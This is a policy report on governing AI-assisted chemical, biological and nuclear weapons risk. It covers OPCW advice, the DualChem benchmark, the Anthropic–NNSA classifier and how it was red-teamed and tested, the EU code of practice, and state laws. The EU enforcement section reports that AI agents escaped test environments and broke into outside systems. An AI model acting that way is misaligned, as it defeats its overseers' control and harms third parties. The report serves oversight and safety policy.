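- The OPCW should keep a list of suppliers of AI tools that plan chemical synthesis, with special attention to those that anyone can use without verification, and talk to the suppliers about the risks.
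- It should build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.
- It should draw up warning signs of AI misuse that national authorities can look for, such as unusual patterns of queries.
- It should monitor automated laboratories and work with the people developing them.
- It should use AI itself to look for potential chemical threats that the schedules miss.
- It should train member states to recognise misuse, and states with advanced AI should pair up with those that have less.

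Most of the rest concern the OPCW's own operations, such as processing states' declarations and training inspectors.

Nearly all of this is advice to the OPCW, and none of it binds an AI company. The working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but it describes safeguards that suppliers of chemical AI tools could adopt, including identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. It also suggests that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards, which might give those safeguards more force if customers or governments began asking for a certificate.

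The group's discussion of warning signs draws partly on AI 800-1, a draft guide on misuse that NIST appears never to have finished. So the draft has had at least some influence outside the United States.

Automated laboratories could weaken chemical weapons controls that rely on watching who buys materials and equipment. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the work. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services, which mostly have ordinary scientific uses. Because the customer may never handle a chemical, the provider is best placed to run checks, much as DNA suppliers are in biology.

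*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends letting a language model propose experiments while independent controls limit which chemicals and actions are available to it, keep a record and allow an emergency stop. These controls seem a better safeguard than having a second AI model approve the first one's plans, since both models might make the same mistake. The OPCW can encourage providers to adopt such controls but has no power to require them.

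### The response from member states

When Arias presented the working group's report in March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it before he could endorse it. Germany's deputy representative welcomed the recommendations and the creation of an AI adviser post, and said his government looked forward to "concrete steps" (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*).

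Steps since then have mostly been meetings and training. In June, the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). Sabrina Dallafior replaced Arias in July. In October, Britain urged member states to update the inspection system for new technology, including through the treaty's 2028 review conference (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). If states wait for that conference, any major change is about two years away.

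Biology is further behind than chemistry. The Biological Weapons Convention had no scientific advisory body in February 2024, when IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts to Trieste to test how one might work. They used AI as the test topic and concluded that someone needed to review it continuously, as the OPCW's advisers already do for chemistry.

Some governments describe the threat more strongly than the working group did. At a conference in London in October 2026, the acting head of the Pentagon's CBRN defence programmes, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, said that AI, automated chemistry and other technologies were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*). She may have seen classified evidence for this, but the public evidence comes mainly from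 written tests.

### What DualChem measured

Earlier tests had shown that AI models know a lot of chemistry. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every leading model tested scored well above the human expert score of 43.3% on questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. On a separate set of hazardous chemistry requests, some models refused only about a third.

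DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026, focuses on requests that are harder to judge. A graduate student and someone making a weapon might ask the same question about purifying a compound, and a model cannot reliably distinguish between them. The benchmark's 600 questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, developed the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level expertise checked them.

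NIST's AI centre (CAISI) and other government experts advised Scale on what its DualChem benchmark should cover and how to classify the questions. Scale did this work under a research agreement signed with the centre in February 2025. DualChem does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports results for more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a language model and about 48% with one.

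Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and still gave a substantive answer. Recognising a risk is not always a reason to refuse. The questions were written to be ones that a legitimate chemist might ask, so a model that refused them all would be useless for ordinary chemistry.

More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that she would expect them to. The models' ratings of how serious a dual-use risk was also matched the experts' ratings only weakly. Training a model to refuse whenever it notices a risk would therefore block a lot of harmless work and might still miss some of the worst requests. Checking who the user is could help, because it supplies information that the question leaves out.

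### What DualChem cannot show

DualChem measures the quality of answers, but making a weapon takes much more than a good answer. The OPCW's working group lists the traditional obstacles as practical know-how, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. AI may make practical know-how less of an obstacle, but a written test can't show by how much. The 2025 laboratory trial with biology novices is a good reason to be careful with DualChem's figures, though results in chemistry might differ.

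The rise from 32% to 48% was also measured in people who had already studied chemistry, so it is weak evidence about the novices described in most company thresholds. Novices might gain more because they know less, or gain less because they cannot tell when a model is wrong. With a model's help, the participants scored about as well as the average model did alone. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, this suggests that the participants mainly passed on the model's answers.

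Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy in one respect. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the questions are good. Scale also sells testing services to governments and hopes to build similar benchmarks in other fields, so an independent team should ideally repeat the study.

DualChem should be most useful for comparing models over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that evaluators no longer learn anything new from many tasks in biology benchmarks. The top score on DualChem is about 67%, so it can still measure improvement, though at the current rate of progress that may not last long.

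### Whether chemistry belongs with biology

Anthropic and OpenAI each apply one set of thresholds to both chemical and biological weapons. This makes sense because both kinds of weapon require laboratory skill that a novice lacks, so the same threat model fits both, and a company can use one system of filters and identity checks.

The chemical and biological weapons treaties also overlap. Arias said that member states could deal with the toxin in the Navalny case under either treaty. The OPCW has since held its first joint training with the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, according to its report to the UN (OPCW). Britain has backed a proposal for an OPCW network of laboratories that can identify biological toxins.

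Biological and chemical weapons can cause harm on very different scales. A pathogen can multiply and spread from person to person, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone makes and releases. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI, argues that tests designed mainly by biologists can overlook abilities that matter in chemistry, such as turning a laboratory process into large-scale production. A commenter objected that biology deserves priority because a pandemic could kill far more people. The chemist accepted the difference but replied that chemistry still needs its own tests.

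Both positions have merit. It makes sense for a company to spend more on preventing a pandemic, and sharing safeguards between the two fields is efficient. A combined threshold is harder to justify. A model reaches it by being dangerous in either field, so a company whose model has crossed it because of biology has less reason to test the model's chemistry capabilities.

The physical checks differ too. DNA screening may catch an order for the gene behind a protein toxin, but not a nerve agent, which isn't made from DNA. If a model's safeguards fail in chemistry, the remaining protection is controls on chemicals and equipment, which work least well for unlisted substances. Companies could keep their combined thresholds and still publish separate results for chemistry, so outsiders could see whether anyone had tested it properly.

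## Nuclear weapons: standards that rest on classified knowledge

Scale AI could hire chemists to write DualChem's questions and check the answers. US secrecy law would restrict a company that tried to do the same for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to write and check good questions is classified. The most developed public example of a nuclear safeguard therefore comes from a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

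The worry is that someone could use an AI model to learn how to make a nuclear weapon or a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. AI in nuclear command and control is a separate subject because it concerns how states manage the weapons they already have and decide whether to use them.

### Why a company cannot write its own test

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or producing the material for them, is Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other government information generally becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

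It is unclear how far this binds private citizens who work something out from public sources. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question.

A company can still test whether a model knows textbook physics, but answers to questions that textbooks don't cover are much harder to judge. An outside physicist may not know whether such an answer would work, and a weapons scientist who does know can't tell the company, because confirming that an answer is right could itself reveal a secret. A well-chosen question could also reveal a secret by showing which problems a bomb-maker has to solve.

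Companies would run their own chemical and biological tests under the draft guide AI 800-1, but for nuclear weapons, officials have to do much of the testing and grading themselves.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. The work took place in a top secret setting, as a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the partners had also built a classifier to spot worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it:

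1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. NNSA drew on that work to write a list of risk indicators, which help to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
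4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

This arrangement kept NNSA's classified information and Anthropic's user conversations private. But outsiders can't inspect the indicators or the test prompts, so they have to trust the two organisations that built the classifier. Outsiders can judge DNA screening more easily because NIST publishes the make-up of its test, the pass mark and the median scores.

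### What the test figures show

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been worrying and about 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the worrying ones.

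Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics, it would flag 2,000 of them.

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A moderate number of false alarms is therefore tolerable if a later check catches them before they affect the user.

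It is harder to say how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses. The test prompts were based on NNSA's own examples, so they probably resembled what the classifier was built to find, while a real attacker would try to disguise the request. Anthropic has one piece of evidence from outside the test: the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of its red-teamers sent Claude without knowing the classifier was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no figures, and the red-teamers meant their prompts to look suspicious.

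Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors traffic, and did not say that it blocks answers.

### Whether Claude has any secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf considers Anthropic's promise security theatre. She has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

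She is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen. But Anthropic can't easily confirm that its training data contains no secrets, because it would need to know the secrets to look for them. The internet also has decades of leaks, declassified papers and amateur research, and a capable model might connect pieces that are harmless separately. NNSA's testers are well placed to find out whether Claude does this.

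The findings are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude knew more than it should, which would make the classifier important now, or knew nothing useful, which would make it mostly a safeguard against misuse of future models. Anthropic's decision to build the classifier is weak evidence either way, since the company tends to add safeguards before it has proof that they are needed.

### Whether other companies have adopted it

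Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, it says it hopes the partnership can be "a blueprint that any AI developer can use" to build similar safeguards with NNSA. The company also told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have said publicly that it uses the classifier or has built its own with NNSA. The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on nuclear and radiological threats, which is meant to develop a shared understanding of tests, safeguards and likely attackers. But as of December 2025, the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* named no company that had adopted the classifier, and the only news item it listed was a report on Anthropic's announcement.

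This silence doesn't prove that nobody else uses it. The Forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on what to look for could also help an attacker. A company might also prefer not to reveal which conversations it monitors, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing has a safeguard.

Developers outside the United States may not have the same option, because NNSA has obvious reasons not to share its indicators with a French or Chinese company.

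### What remains of the federal testing role

The Energy Department's role began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required it to develop ways to test whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical hazards. In October 2024, a national security memorandum called on the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios reported. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but NNSA kept working with Anthropic, and they announced the classifier in August 2025.

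The interagency task force TRAINS has also survived. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* linked it to the memorandum when the task force started in November 2024, and listed radiological and nuclear security first among the subjects it would cover. The founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and carry out red-teaming together. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies.

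It is less clear how much the task force tests models on nuclear questions. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that it was to carry out the evaluations under the testing agreements that NIST's AI centre signed that month. Its members could presumably include nuclear questions, but the centre's stated priorities gave them no particular reason to.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, has since taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA is used to handling secrets, but it would still need NNSA and the weapons laboratories to judge a model's answer about bomb design.

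A dispute with the Pentagon put Anthropic's own partnership in doubt in early 2026. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon refused, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

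Anthropic challenged the ban in court, and relations gradually improved. They worsened again in June, when the White House ordered the company to block foreign access to its newest models, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic employees and industry experts allege Trump’s model meddling is targeted*.

It is not publicly known whether NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, since it already has the indicators. But it would have nobody qualified to tell it when the indicators need changing, or whether a more capable model can provide nuclear weapons information that earlier models could not. A dispute over military contracts should not be able to cut off a safety test, and a separate legal basis for the testing might prevent that.

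NNSA has shown interest in working with more companies. In December 2025, it asked AI developers, cloud providers, universities and think tanks for ideas on how to build and run AI in classified environments and how to structure partnerships (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025)). The request was mainly about using AI for the agency's own work, but a classified system that can run commercial models would also be a good place to test them.

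### Why companies rank nuclear risk below biology

Company safety frameworks treat nuclear weapons in quite different ways:

| Company | How its framework treats nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research category, which the company studies but for which it sets no High or Critical level |
| Anthropic | Part of its CBRN threshold as late as February 2026, but outside its current thresholds |
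| Google | Part of the same CBRN threshold as biological and chemical weapons |
| Amazon | Part of the same CBRN threshold as biological and chemical weapons |

A company can put nuclear and biological risks under the same threshold and still give them unequal attention. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic said it focused mainly on biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It relied on partners to assess the others. The card's section on radiological and nuclear risks is less than a page long, while the one on biology runs to about twelve. By September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had no nuclear section.

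The main reason for this ranking is that most people who wanted to build a nuclear bomb would be stopped by a lack of material, not a lack of knowledge. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and guarded, and making either takes large industrial plants that are difficult to hide. Iraq failed to build a bomb even with a government's resources. Someone with a perfect design from an AI model would still have no material. The materials for making a pathogen are much easier to get, so advice from a model could make more of a difference.

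This reasoning is sound for a lone novice but weaker in other cases. A state that already has fissile material, or a group that stole some, would be short of knowledge, which a model could help with. Radiological weapons don't need fissile material. They can be made from radioactive sources used in hospitals and factories, which are generally easier to get than plutonium, though such weapons would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb or a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that attackers could use AI to help target sites that process nuclear or radiological material, which would not require building a bomb.

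Companies may also rank nuclear risk lower because they can't fully measure it. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk closely is that it is measurable, and a company without classified knowledge can measure nuclear risk only partly. A low ranking could therefore mean either that the danger is small or that the company cannot tell how large it is.

NNSA could publish whether each model it tests gives more help than the open literature. It would have to hold back a bad result until the developer had fixed the problem, since announcing it would show attackers which model to use. Even a late, very brief finding would give companies a better basis for their rankings than they have now.

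## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

US officials can test an AI model for weapons risks only if its developer agrees. European Union law, by contrast, requires companies that sell the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that those models help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Companies can show that they meet this legal duty by following a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the legal duty.

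### How the law and the code fit together

The EU's AI Act has basic rules for all general-purpose AI models and extra rules for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced abilities could cause harm on a large scale. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among its examples of large-scale harm.

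The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, such as how to test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which covers weapons, applies only to the few developers whose models have systemic risk.

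These developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US Congress.

In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lead drafters said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They were worried by estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding a capability-based test, and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

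For biology, the threshold may also be too high. Even the largest biological design models in Epoch AI's survey fall below it, and a model that works only with protein sequences may not count as general-purpose anyway. The code therefore leaves out most of these models. However, the proposed EU Biotech Act would require DNA suppliers to check orders, including those for sequences these models design.

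The code covers part of this gap. Companies must test a general-purpose model with the kinds of tools its users are likely to connect to it. If users are likely to have an AI agent run a protein design tool, the company should test the two together.

### What the code requires for CBRN risk

A company that follows the chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It cannot skip CBRN on the grounds that weapons are irrelevant to its model. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is close to the White House's 2023 wording. It also includes significantly increasing the harm those actors could do, so a model that helped only experts could count if it made their weapons much more harmful.

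For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable "tiers", the code's term for capability thresholds. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so the company has to keep adding tiers as its models improve. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

If "measurable" is read strictly, Anthropic, which has signed the code, should be able to tell the Commission what result would put a model over its CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz found that detail missing.

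The code leaves each company to set the tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The American draft guide AI 800-1 also lets companies decide how much risk to accept, but the code requires them to justify their choice to a regulator and allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail.

OpenAI and Google both allow themselves to consider rivals' less protected models when deciding on safeguards. The chapter has no such exception for safeguards against misuse, though a company could try to write one into its own criteria. Its security requirements do exempt a company from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

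The code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single risk. A company could argue that a biological tier is enough to cover that risk, but it would still have to assess nuclear and radiological risks, which Anthropic's current thresholds leave out. The code allows "proxy evaluations for classified materials", so a company without access to nuclear secrets can use substitute tests.

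### One model near a biological threshold

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training its first model above the compute threshold. Its lowest biological tier is significant help to a novice who wants to make a known pathogen, and the model turns out to be close to it. The process would go roughly like this:

1. **Notification.** The company notifies the Commission that it has a model above the threshold. It then has four weeks to approve a safety framework, which must also be ready at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.
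2. **Early checks.** During training, the company runs quick automated tests at points it has set in advance. Scores on laboratory questions jump, so it looks more closely at biology.
3. **Scenarios.** Staff describe how someone could use the model to cause biological harm. They draw on published research, past incidents, interviews with experts and what rival models can do.
4. **Full tests.** Staff test a version with as few safeguards as possible and put in at least as much skill and effort as a likely attacker would. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators also test the model.
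5. **Decision.** The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. The model is just below the tier but within the safety margin, so the company decides that the risk is not yet acceptable.
6. **Safeguards.** It adds filters, offers looser access only to vetted users and tightens security around the weights. After trying to break the filters, it repeats the assessment. It can release the model only if it now finds the risk acceptable.
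7. **Report.** By the release date, it gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.
8. **After release.** The company gives some outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and promises not to retaliate if they publish what they find. It generally updates the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable.

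The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore have the model for three weeks before the regulator sees all the test results. This is a reasonable risk if the company runs the model on its own servers, where it can withdraw it, but three weeks is too late if the company publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them.

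The code lets a company skip outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The company shows this partly with simple benchmarks, and it must have no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. Relying on benchmarks is a problem in biology because many of the simple tests no longer distinguish between the best models.

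### Reporting a serious incident

If the model contributes to serious harm, or the company has good reason to suspect that it did, the company must send a first report within a set time of learning of the model's involvement:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
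| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting timetable does not seem to have been written with contagious disease in mind, since ten days is a long time in an outbreak. But the company has also promised to report without undue delay, so it should not wait for the deadline.

The code probably sets no deadline for reporting a foiled plot. If a company catches a user seeking help with a pathogen and blocks the account, the code would most likely treat this as a near miss, because nobody came to harm. The company may then have to update its Model Report, and if it later reports a serious incident, it should mention any related pattern of near misses. But the AI Office could still learn too late about the cases most useful for understanding how people try to misuse these models.

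### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model above the compute threshold, so the weapons provisions would not affect them.

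xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supports AI safety, but it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Its objection was therefore not to the provisions on weapons.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code and still had not signed by the end of July 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

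Signing the code commits a company to more than the Seoul pledge did. Mistral AI signed the Seoul pledge but had not published a safety framework by the end of 2025. Under the code, it must have one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may see much less than the AI Office does.

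### What a company must do if it does not sign

Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the code. A developer that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the law by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It could use its own safety framework, but would have to persuade the AI Office that the framework meets the legal requirements.

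In practice, the code will probably influence what the AI Office expects of all developers, including those that haven't signed it. In November 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described using outside experts to test a very capable model as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A developer that hadn't signed and had used no outside evaluators would therefore need to explain why.

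The Commission says that signing the code reduces paperwork and gives companies more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Commission's first enforcement actions suggest that signing does not protect a company from close attention.

### Enforcement since August 2026

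On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. A company with turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

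Another regulation took effect on 10 August. It covers how companies must give the Commission access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts to help it, and how it runs cases that could end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.

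The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This casts doubt on whether they would quickly notice and report a model's role in a biological incident, which could be harder to trace.

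On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A broad exemption would also give the Commission less power over weapons risks before a model's release, when somebody could steal the model or a member of staff could misuse it.

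None of these cases is about CBRN weapons. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, warned before enforcement began that regulators should not neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also quotes her as saying that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. So far, cyber incidents have set that tone almost entirely, although the August questions about outside evaluation and monitoring also apply to biology.

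### Whether a European standard will replace the code

Companies can use the code to show compliance until European harmonised standards come into effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

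No public timetable seems to exist for a standard on models with systemic risk, so the code will probably remain the main route to compliance for some time. Its drafters asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review around July 2027.

A standard could settle questions that the code leaves to companies, such as what result on a biological test should trigger stronger safeguards. But it could also lock companies into a test that no longer suits newer models. It may be better to standardise how companies run and report tests, and set the thresholds in a document that the Commission can revise more quickly.

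### The complaints of burden and weakness

Critics who call the code too burdensome point mainly to the work it requires. A company has to write a framework, run lengthy tests, find outside evaluators and keep updating its reports. The US government has also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, so a large fine could lead to a trade dispute.

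The argument that the code is too burdensome is fairly weak for the biggest developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks and tested their models for weapons risks before the code existed. Much of the extra work is showing the results to a regulator. The argument is stronger for a small company whose model has only just passed the compute threshold, but the code lets smaller firms submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. METR has also published a sample framework that anyone can copy, although it follows the code's third draft rather than the final text.

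Civil society groups mostly worry that the rules depend too much on what companies say about themselves. In November 2026, three of these groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to move from asking questions to testing models, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

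The Commission has begun to address this. It is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it has a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it. It has also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, as the code's drafters asked.

It has made less progress on staffing. The drafters endorsed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. In July 2026 the safety team had 38, and the whole office had 145. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget and would still leave the office short of 200.

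More staff would not solve the problem for nuclear weapons. Signatories may leave information out of a Model Report if their country's national security laws require it, so an American company might be unable to show the AI Office what government testers found when they questioned its model about bomb design. The office can test the model itself, but judging the answers requires knowledge that France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has as much reason as the United States to keep secret.

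## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

US states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI developers. Under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Publishing a framework had previously been voluntary. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws cover CBRN weapons but, like the EU's code of practice, let each developer decide how dangerous a model must be to require additional safeguards.

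### How SB 53 became milder

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked experts to advise on a replacement. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which wanted to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audit. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

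### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

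The definition excludes information that anyone can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives it too. OpenAI and Google both allow for that kind of reasoning in their own frameworks.

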